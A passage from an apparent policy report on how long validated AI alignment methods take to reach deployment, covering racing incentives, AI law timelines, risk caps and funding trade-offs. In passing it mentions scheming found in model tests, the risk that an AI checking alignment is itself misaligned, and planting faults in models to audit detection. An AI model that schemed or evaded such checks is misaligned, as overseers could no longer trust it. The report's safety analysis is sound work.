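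*Against racing to AGI* models the incentives to race as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe. Only the order of these numbers matters, and even with the lower figure, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their case against racing therefore depends on changing what the other side will do, through cooperation or deterrence, and they are unsure whether a country should hold back if its opponent is certain to race. Developers deciding whether to adopt a costly alignment method could be in the same position, with each preferring that everybody adopt it but still skipping it.

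### Less time at each level of capability

Racing can also reduce how much safety work gets done at each stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Each model generation is then at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety research. They should expect to know less about alignment when any given level of capability arrives.

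Slowing AI down would also slow alignment research to some extent, because researchers need capable models both as subjects and as assistants. A year of delay may therefore bring less progress than a year spent with better models. But the argument for slowing down is about how much researchers know at each level of capability, and a faster race doesn't give them better models at a given level, only less time before more capable models replace those at the frontier.

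Competition may also draw people and computing power away from safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the team behind its four-year alignment plan. According to reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, it broke that promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

An adoption lag makes it more harmful to move quickly through capability levels. Suppose every generation of models needs its own version of an alignment method, which developers get working eight months after the generation arrives. If a new generation arrives every 12 months, the latest models are aligned for the last four months of each cycle, or a third of the time. If a race shortens the cycle to six months, each generation is replaced before its method works, so the latest models are never aligned. Faster AI agents might shorten the engineering too, but to keep the latest models aligned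 for a third of a six-month cycle, developers would have to cut the eight months to four, including any time spent on testing.

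## How long laws and standards take to apply

If an alignment method makes a model slower or more expensive, some developers may adopt it only when a law requires it. No legislature has yet required one, but several governments have regulated AI in other ways, and the dates of those rules give some idea of how long the legal stage could take.

| Rule | Proposed | Approved | Duty applies | Authorities can enforce it | Months from proposal to duty |
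|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 51 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | August 2028 | 87 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026, with gaps | 8 to 9 |
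| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China's labelling rules for AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | 12 |

The European Union's rules have taken the longest to apply. The European Commission proposed a general AI law in April 2021. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024, with duties that start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties under the law since August 2025, but enforcement began only on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These developers therefore could not be fined for ignoring their duties until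 63 months after the proposal.

That figure slightly overstates the EU's delay, because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which saved the years it takes to start a new bill. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 covered the models behind chatbots. Counting from then, the duties took about 26 months to apply and 38 to become enforceable.

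In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose the other stages of the lag take two years and legislators start work on the day of the discovery. A law that takes 12 months adds nothing to the lag, so the probability of success stays at 50%. The probability falls to 35% if a developer that matters waits 51 months for a law, and to 28% if it waits 63 months.

California was much quicker. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and its duties applied within a year. However, the governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. California took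 almost 23 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, and it ended up with a weaker rule. The table leaves out bills that failed, so it makes legislation look faster than it is.

Members of the U.S. House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on overseeing frontier AI, on July 23, 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after the discussion draft it came from. But a law that starts quickly can still take years to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report.

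Chinese agencies can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. They published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and applied the final version four months later. The labelling rules took a year, and a mandatory national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day. A general AI law is taking longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its 2023 work plan, and on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Until there is a draft, nobody can say whether the law will take closer to four months or several years, as in the EU.

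### Waiting for technical standards

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, and leaves the technical details to standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. The standards bodies ran late, as did many of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies.

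The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems inside products. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through, told colleagues that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

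The postponement itself took eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline it moved. The law firm Garrigues writes in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that it was published "at the very last minute". Until then, companies had to prepare for the original deadline without knowing whether it would hold.

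Alignment could easily run into the same problem. A legislature can require developers to use "appropriate" alignment methods before anyone knows what those are, but companies and inspectors then need a standard that specifies which methods qualify. If experts can start writing that standard only after a method has been validated, writing it adds years to the lag, regardless of the date in the law.

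For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster instrument, a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts started drafting it in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties applied. Developers can rely on the code to show they comply with the Act. Most large developers signed within weeks, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

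A code of this kind could spread a new alignment method in less than a year, but it can't bind a company that won't sign it. The Omnibus describes codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. That was one of the few ways to turn a voluntary practice into a common rule without new legislation.

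### The ban on nudification apps

The same Omnibus contains the fastest EU rule in the table, a ban on nudification apps. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Parliament asked for a ban in March (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators reached agreement on May 7, and the ban has applied since December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

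It probably helped that the harm was obvious, hardly anyone wanted to defend the product, a bill that could carry the ban was already halfway through the legislature, and the ban didn't have to wait for a technical standard. An alignment rule might pass similarly fast after a serious incident that people survived and understood. But a fault that nobody has noticed creates no pressure for a rule, and if the first serious failure is irreversible, the pressure comes too late.

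Even this rule took effect in some countries before anyone there could enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. Belgium's draft law was awaiting a parliamentary vote, with no date set. This matters less for a handful of frontier developers, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly.

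### Which rules could take in a new method

Some rules would cover a new alignment method automatically and others would need rewriting first, depending mostly on whether the rule names a method, sets an outcome, or requires disclosure or outside assessment.

A law could require developers to use a specific method, such as training every model above a certain size with a particular technique. NIST's encryption standards work roughly like this, since they specify the algorithms. Inspectors can check compliance with such a law fairly easily, but legislators can't write it until the method exists, and they have to amend it when a better one comes along.

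A law can avoid repeated amendments by referring to an outside standard that experts update. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes this for measuring the early signs of dangerous capabilities. Companies would first agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and official standards organisations would then refine it. The same route could work for an alignment method. The industry stage could begin immediately, but the official stage is the kind of work on which CEN and CENELEC fell behind.

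A law that sets an outcome, such as the nudification ban, leaves the choice of method to the developer. An image generator that could foreseeably undress people is illegal unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including refusal training and filters, but doesn't require any specific one. Under the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

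If a rule with that wording covered loss of control of AI, an alignment method that researchers validated in January 2030 would become part of the state of the art. A developer that ignored it would then be in breach without any new vote. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models is broad enough to work similarly. Lawyers would still argue about when a new method becomes the state of the art, and if a company went to court, settling that could take months or years.

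The word "demonstrably" is the harder problem. An inspector can test in an afternoon whether an app generates fake nude images of people, but there is no equivalent test yet for loss of control. An outcome rule for alignment therefore depends on the same slow validation as the alignment method itself.

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 could easily accommodate a new method but wouldn't require anyone to use it. A developer would have to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, so outsiders could see if the method was missing. Embarrassment might be enough to make a developer adopt a cheap method, but a company could still publish an honest plan that leaves out an expensive one.

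Mandatory outside assessment goes further, but how far depends on what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed US framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's staff and tools.

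Congressman Sam Liccardo's bill would reward companies whose models met the industry's best safety practices, as identified by CAISI, with protection from liability under state law. In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Liccardo expects CAISI to raise the standard as practices improve. Once one company used a new alignment method, CAISI could require it of every company that wanted the protection. But a company could decline the protection and skip the method, and before the method was discovered, the industry's best practices might still be far from safe.

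### A legal cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule on outcomes that would bind developers before anyone knows which alignment method works. The government would cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month.

Several outside assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's planned operations over a coming period, including its use of unreleased models, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. The estimates must cover future operations because an inspection after an irreversible failure would come too late. A company whose average exceeded the cap would have to slow down, withdraw a model or make its work safer.

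A proven alignment method would lower the assessed risk of any company that used it. Suppose the assessors put a company's risk at 2% a month and believe a new method would cut it by three quarters. Adopting the method would lower the risk to 0.5%, and the company could go back to developing faster models. The cap would thus give companies a commercial reason, which voluntary adoption lacks, to adopt a method whose benefits customers can't see. The legal stage would last only as long as assessors need to examine the evidence.

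A 1% monthly risk is still very high. The AI Futures Project itself compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined probability of catastrophe would be 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. A monthly cap therefore allows more total risk the longer development takes. Gan, who modelled such caps, notes that a limit on cumulative risk would control the total directly.

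The biggest weakness of the cap on near-term risk is that nobody knows how to measure that risk. If three assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is 1.2% and the company is over the limit. If the third assessor agreed with the second, the average would be 0.4%, well under the limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't include such estimates. It also expects companies to put pressure on the assessors, and warns that a government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be hard to prove. The cap may also give companies little reason to fund long-term alignment research.

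For these reasons, the proposal treats the cap as the best rule in the long run but not the first to introduce. The government could start with a temporary pause, or require companies to spend, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, shares that auditors can check more objectively. It could also let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. These rules don't specify an alignment method either, but they give a developer no credit for adopting one.

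The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some limits today with almost no preparation, although certain measures, such as creating an agency that can compel audits, may need Congress. The group's members most want limits in place when AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. A law proposed in December 2026 that moved as fast as SB 53 would apply by the end of 2027. If it moved at the pace of the EU's duties for general-purpose AI, enforcement would begin in March 2032.

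### Does regulation shorten the lag?

The best argument for regulation is that it can reach a developer that would otherwise never adopt the method. For that company the lag has no end, so even a slow law is an improvement. In the earlier example of five developers, a law that raised each one's chance of making the extra effort from 90% to 99% would raise the chance that all five did so from 59% to 95%. A law would also protect willing companies from being undercut, since their competitors would face the same cost. Companies may start complying well before enforcement begins, as the code of practice suggests.

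The AI Act also applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell AI systems or models there (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This gives the EU some influence over American and Chinese developers, but less over a company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use, and none over one that stays out of the European market.

Critics can fairly reply that the law will come too late. If the legal process starts only after the discovery and takes the EU's 51 months, it will miss any capability date within the next four years. Existing systems may also get extra time. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline from its new requirements unless their design changes significantly, much as the car safety laws applied only to new cars.

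That exemption could discourage improvements. If a system's design changes significantly after the deadline, the system must meet the full requirements, including an assessment of whether it conforms. If retraining with a better alignment method counted as such a change, the owner of an old system could avoid the requirements by not retraining it. This is one interpretation of how the rule could work, and no company is known to have acted on it.

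Rules can also keep an outdated method in use. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so it has little legal reason to go beyond them, even after researchers find something better. Safety documents in this field age quickly. Pistillo observes that OpenAI's safety policy of December 2023 didn't cover scheming, which was found in tests of the company's models within about a year. OpenAI could rewrite the policy itself, but if a legislature had written the same policy into law, adding scheming would have required a new vote.

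These objections apply most strongly to a law that names a method, especially one drafted after the discovery, and much less to an existing rule that sets an outcome. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating now but build the ability to regulate competently later. For alignment, that could mean hiring evaluators, giving them access to companies and passing a general duty whose details a regulator can update. The risk is that a government postpones the binding part until it is sure there is a danger, and the law then takes another four years even though the evaluators are ready.

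## What the lag implies for where effort should go

Implementation work, such as hiring evaluators and passing a general safety duty in advance, shortens the adoption lag rather than bringing the solution date forward. It draws on the same money, and often the same people, as the search for a solution. In the bell-curve model, a year gained either way is worth the same, so implementation work is the better choice only if it takes fewer resources to gain that year.

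### Comparing prices

Nobody has measured the cost of gaining a year by either route, so the prices below are invented. Each row gives the cost of gaining another six months, in millions of dollars.

| Six months gained | By implementation | By discovery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 100 |
| Second | 80 | 110 |
| Third | 160 | 120 |
| Fourth | 320 | 130 |

Shortening implementation is cheap at first because some delays are easy to remove, such as waiting for paperwork before outside testers can start. It then gets much more expensive because what remains is slow testing and negotiation. A funder with $220 million does best by paying for the first two steps in speeding up implementation and the first step in speeding up discovery, which together gain 18 months. Spending it all on either one would gain 12. With a three-year lag, gaining 12 months raises the probability of success from 43%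 to 50%, and gaining 18 months raises it to 54%.

The best choice changes if discovery research also speeds up capabilities. Suppose every six months gained through discovery brings dangerous AI three months closer. A net gain of six months then takes two steps of discovery, which cost $210 million, while the third step of implementation costs only $160 million.

The constant-rate model favours implementation a little more. In its main example, making the average discovery date about 1.6 years earlier helps as much as cutting the lag by one year. Cutting the lag by a year would therefore be worth up to about 1.6 times as much effort as making discovery a year earlier.

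### How near a solution is

The price comparison hides a more basic disagreement about whether anyone is likely to find a solution at all. The table compares doubling the rate of discovery with cutting the lag by one year, using the constant-rate model with a three-year lag and an average wait of ten years for dangerous capability.

| Average wait for a solution | Probability of success | Gain from doubling the discovery rate | Gain from a lag one year shorter |
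|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7% | 5.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 6.7 years | 44% | 11.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 1 year | 67% | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |

If a solution is a century away on average, a shorter lag is almost useless, because there will probably be nothing to deploy. If it is a year away, discovery is no longer the main obstacle and the lag matters more. The two gains are equal at an average wait of about 2.4 years. (Doubling the discovery rate may of course cost far more than removing a year of lag, or far less if the field is small.)

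People who disagree about how close alignment is to being solved should therefore disagree about where to spend money. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's optimism has good reason to work on implementation. Someone who thinks no current approach will work on superhuman systems should put most of their effort into discovery or into delaying the capability date. Scher and colleagues take the second view and call for a halt.

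### When one stage holds up the others

Spending money to speed up one stage doesn't shorten the lag if another stage finishes just as late or later. In the overlapping example from the start of the report, adoption by the other developers and the safety law both finish in month 24, so speeding up only one of them leaves the lag unchanged. To cut the lag to 21 months, a funder has to pay to finish both three months sooner.

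Starting early can break such a tie. If legislators begin a general law a year before the discovery, it passes in month 12, and every month saved on adoption then shortens the lag by a month. This is a reason to work out which chain of steps is longest before trying to speed up any of them, and to check again afterward, because the longest chain changes.

### Work that extra people can't speed up

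Adding people speeds up some kinds of research much more than others. Nate Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Research that brings dangerous AI two years closer then guarantees failure, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

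Soares thinks researchers can observe how current models behave mostly in parallel. He considers theoretical work on how minds pursue goals mostly serial, since a field may need several rounds of better concepts, perhaps each from a new generation of researchers. He concludes that researchers who justify capabilities work by its benefits for alignment are usually using up serial time, which is scarcer, to gain parallel time, which is plentiful.

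The 25-year estimate is the weakest part of his argument. It reflects how long people take to rebuild a field, and AI systems have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics, one of the fields he draws on. Finding the right concepts may still be slower than solving a clearly stated problem. But even if the serial part of discovery takes five years instead of 25, hiring more people late won't replace it.

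Implementation has serial parts too. A test that watches a model through six months of use takes six months, whatever the budget. Money can help by paying for several attempts at once. In the earlier example of six-month tests with an even chance of success, validation took 16 months on average. If a developer tests two methods side by side and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 75%, and the average falls to about nine months. With four methods it falls to just under seven. The average can't fall below six months however many methods are tested, and methods built on the same idea may well fail together, which would make the extra tests much less useful.

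A funder who wants to cut the lag below six months has to shorten the test itself. That takes research into validation, which may have its own steps that must be done one after another, so it is better to start before anyone announces a solution.

### What can start before the discovery

The philosopher Toby Ord considered the timing of such work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wrote that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so specific research done early often addresses the wrong problem. Someone else might also have done the research anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. He thought it quite plausible that such early research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

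Ord made exceptions for work that changes the direction of a whole effort, improves an organisation's abilities or increases the resources available later, because such work pays off for longer if it starts sooner. He also made an exception for work with serial depth, meaning steps that have to be done one after another, but he was least certain about this one. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

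Much implementation work fits his exceptions, because it builds abilities that would be useful under many different solutions.

| Stage | Possible before a solution exists | Possible only with a method in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Plant known faults in models and count how many an audit finds; agree on how much evidence is enough; arrange access for outside testers | Test the method, including on the finished production model |
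| Engineering | Make retraining and retesting fast; build automatic checks that training follows the developer's own safety rules | Fit the method to each model and reduce its alignment tax |
| Adoption | Agree on how competitors will share safety results; rehearse with an existing method | Transfer the method and adapt it to each company's training |
| Law | Pass a general duty; hire evaluators; let a regulator update the details | Write the standard that specifies which methods qualify |

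Frontier developers could run a simple rehearsal with an existing safety practice, such as Google's rule against penalizing a model's written reasoning. They could time how long each company takes to apply it everywhere and to satisfy an outside auditor that it has. This would measure part of the lag directly and show which step is slowest. A real solution would probably take longer, because it would be less familiar and would need proof that it works on superhuman systems.

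When Ord wrote, experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he recommended spending most of the next decade on general resources before turning to specific research. That decade is over, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for fully automated software engineering now range from 2027 to 2030. By his reasoning, the balance should have moved towards direct work. Efforts to grow resources, in particular, have little time left to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts past growth in the effective altruism community, which has funded and staffed much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources take three to seven years to double.

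Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early arrival also applies to implementation, where it means relying on methods that already exist or nearly do. Forethought similarly thinks detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027.

That doesn't make it safe to postpone everything else. Forethought points out that some work for later scenarios loses value if delayed. One of its examples is a strong AI safety community in China, which would take years to build and would matter more if Chinese developers catch up. It could also shorten the adoption stage by giving Chinese companies people who understand a new method and can judge the evidence for it.

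The essay also suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers, who can start immediately, concentrate on short timelines when trying to prevent an AI takeover. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so their money probably achieves more if automation comes around 2035. Applied to the lag, this suggests that researchers should test and deploy today's methods while funders pay for slower work such as standards and permanent teams of evaluators. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

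### How much AI labour helps

AI agents can already do some of this work, and they help most with engineering. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed its own experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent did the programming for every model, so better coding couldn't explain a better score. Across the eight problems, 24 human experts took part, and the baseline for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

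Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. If fitting a method into a production model takes seven weeks of consecutive experiments, an agent this efficient could finish them in three. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and at the low end the experiments would still take six weeks.

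Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, which reflect the best result they can reach, still double about every 15 months. These gains therefore help routine engineering more than they help with a problem nobody has solved.

A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score, like the problems in *TasteVal*.

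Results are worse on tasks with no clear score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Most other models did little better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points.

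The researchers found these judgements hard as well. Before they discussed their disagreements, they agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they were strongly confident about. If experts agree so little about which research is promising, they may also need a long time to agree that a method is safe enough to rely on. Faster AI agents would not settle whether a method is safe enough unless people trusted the agents' judgement.

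*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness. Six models wrote proposals using only papers available in 2025, and the study compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison partly measures resemblance to human research, and an idea that nobody published could still be good.

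#### Bottlenecks that move

Some scientists in other fields already report that when AI speeds up only some stages of research, work piles up at later ones. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

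Checking AI output also uses up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

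Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because most of their experiments run on computers. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle without a laboratory, though he still expects people to have to validate results in the short and medium term. For alignment, the equivalent of a laboratory bottleneck is a test that requires a system that doesn't exist yet or months of real use. Another problem, which Carlsmith raised, is that an AI checking an alignment method might itself be misaligned.

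AI labour helps with only some parts of adoption and law. An agent could rewrite a method's code for another company's training software, and it could draft a technical standard overnight. It couldn't make a reluctant company accept a slower product or shorten the notice period in a statute.

AI labour may also come too late. Forethought expects that if AI arrives later, progress will probably be slower after AI research is automated. People would then have longer to employ as many human-level AI workers as they could pay for. If AI arrives soon, there may be little time to use such workers before superintelligence, so they would do least to shorten the lag when time is shortest.

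### When only engineering gets faster

Suppose validation, engineering and adoption by other developers take 12 months each, one after another, for a total lag of 36 months. If AI agents make engineering ten times faster and the other stages don't change, engineering takes 1.2 months and the total lag falls by 30%, to 25.2 months.

With the constant rates used earlier, this raises the probability of success from 44% to 49%. If half of the other developers' 12 months is also engineering, the lag falls further, to 19.8 months, and the probability rises to 51%. In the overlapping example, faster engineering would not shorten the lag, because the law would still take 24 months.

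The same agents will probably speed up capability research. The table assumes that the rates of discovery and dangerous capability rise together.

| What gets faster | Lag | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 44% |
| Engineering, tenfold | 25.2 months | 49% |
| Engineering, tenfold; discovery and capabilities, twofold | 25.2 months | 39% |
| Engineering, discovery and capabilities, all tenfold | 25.2 months | 7% |
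| Everything, including validation and adoption, twofold | 18 months | 44% |

Faster engineering helps overall only if discovery and capabilities speed up by less than 43%, because the old lag is 1.43 times the new one (36 months versus 25.2). Even if engineering took no time, the lag would still be 24 months, which could offset an acceleration of only 50%. If only capabilities sped up, an acceleration of about 15% would cancel the benefit of faster engineering.

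The 7% figure comes from an extreme case, in which dangerous capability arrives after one year on average while testing and adopting a method takes two. A developer in that position would have strong reasons to delay, and the model doesn't account for that.

Once engineering takes 1.2 months, halving it again saves 18 days, while halving validation saves six months. In the case where discovery and capabilities are twice as fast, halving validation also raises the probability of success from 39% to 44%. Fast engineering is therefore a reason to move people and money into validation and adoption. Developers could also give more of their AI labour to safety than to capabilities, because if AI speeds up both equally, whichever is behind when automation begins will probably stay behind.

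### Objections to implementation work

#### Preparation may not fit the solution

The nearsightedness Ord describes is a serious problem for anyone preparing for a method nobody has found. With the invented prices above, the first six months of implementation cost $40 million if the preparation is certain to be useful. If it has a 40% chance of fitting the solution, the expected price rises to $100 million, the same as for discovery. At a 10% chance, it is $400 million, and the money would do far more good elsewhere.

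This rules out a lot of specific preparation, such as building software around one favoured method years in advance, but it is a weaker objection to most of the general work listed above. Better ways of finding hidden faults would help with almost any solution, and at an 80% chance of being useful, six months would cost $50 million. Ord's comparison also leaves out a drawback of waiting. Everybody knows what to prepare after the discovery, but any preparation done then is part of the lag.

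#### Cheaper safety could encourage riskier deployment

A developer might hold back a system with obvious faults because nobody would buy it or because its own staff feared it. If safety work fixed the obvious faults but left the deeper ones, the developer might release the system, and the work would then have increased the danger.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, and a new method would cut this to 4%. Suppose also that the developer would certainly deploy the safer version. The method then lowers the risk from 20% to 4% if the developer would have deployed the original anyway, but raises it from zero to 4% if the developer would not have. On average, the method reduces risk as long as the chance that the developer would have deployed the original is above one in five. If the method works less well than everyone believes and the true risk is 10%, that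 chance has to be above one in two.

Competition makes it fairly likely that developers would deploy anyway, as Anthropic expects in its essay on layered audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also makes it easier for firms to agree to slow down. The objection is strongest against work that makes a method cheaper or more convincing before anyone knows whether it works. It applies much less to good validation, which can also give a developer a reason not to deploy.

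#### Developers may do the work anyway

AI companies employ large engineering teams and have strong reasons to fix faults their customers notice. If a $40 million project would shorten the lag by six months and a company has an 80% chance of doing it anyway, an outside funder who pays for it adds only a fifth of the benefit in expectation, so the effective price of the six months is $200 million. If the chance is 20%, the effective price is $50 million.

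Engineering inside one company is therefore usually a poor use of outside money, and outsiders rarely have the access to do it. Companies have less reason to pay for work that helps everyone, such as a shared test for hidden faults or the months of committee work behind a technical standard. A company also can't supply independent evidence about its own models. The spread of RLHF suggests the same division. Companies adopted it readily once it improved their products, but many of them still scored zero on internal audit.

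The objection also applies to discovery, because the leading developers run their own alignment research. How much outsiders add also depends on the time left. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to spend more on preventing an AI takeover if they have longer to notice the danger. So outside work on the slow, shared parts of implementation is hardest to replace if AI arrives soon, but there would also be less time to finish it.
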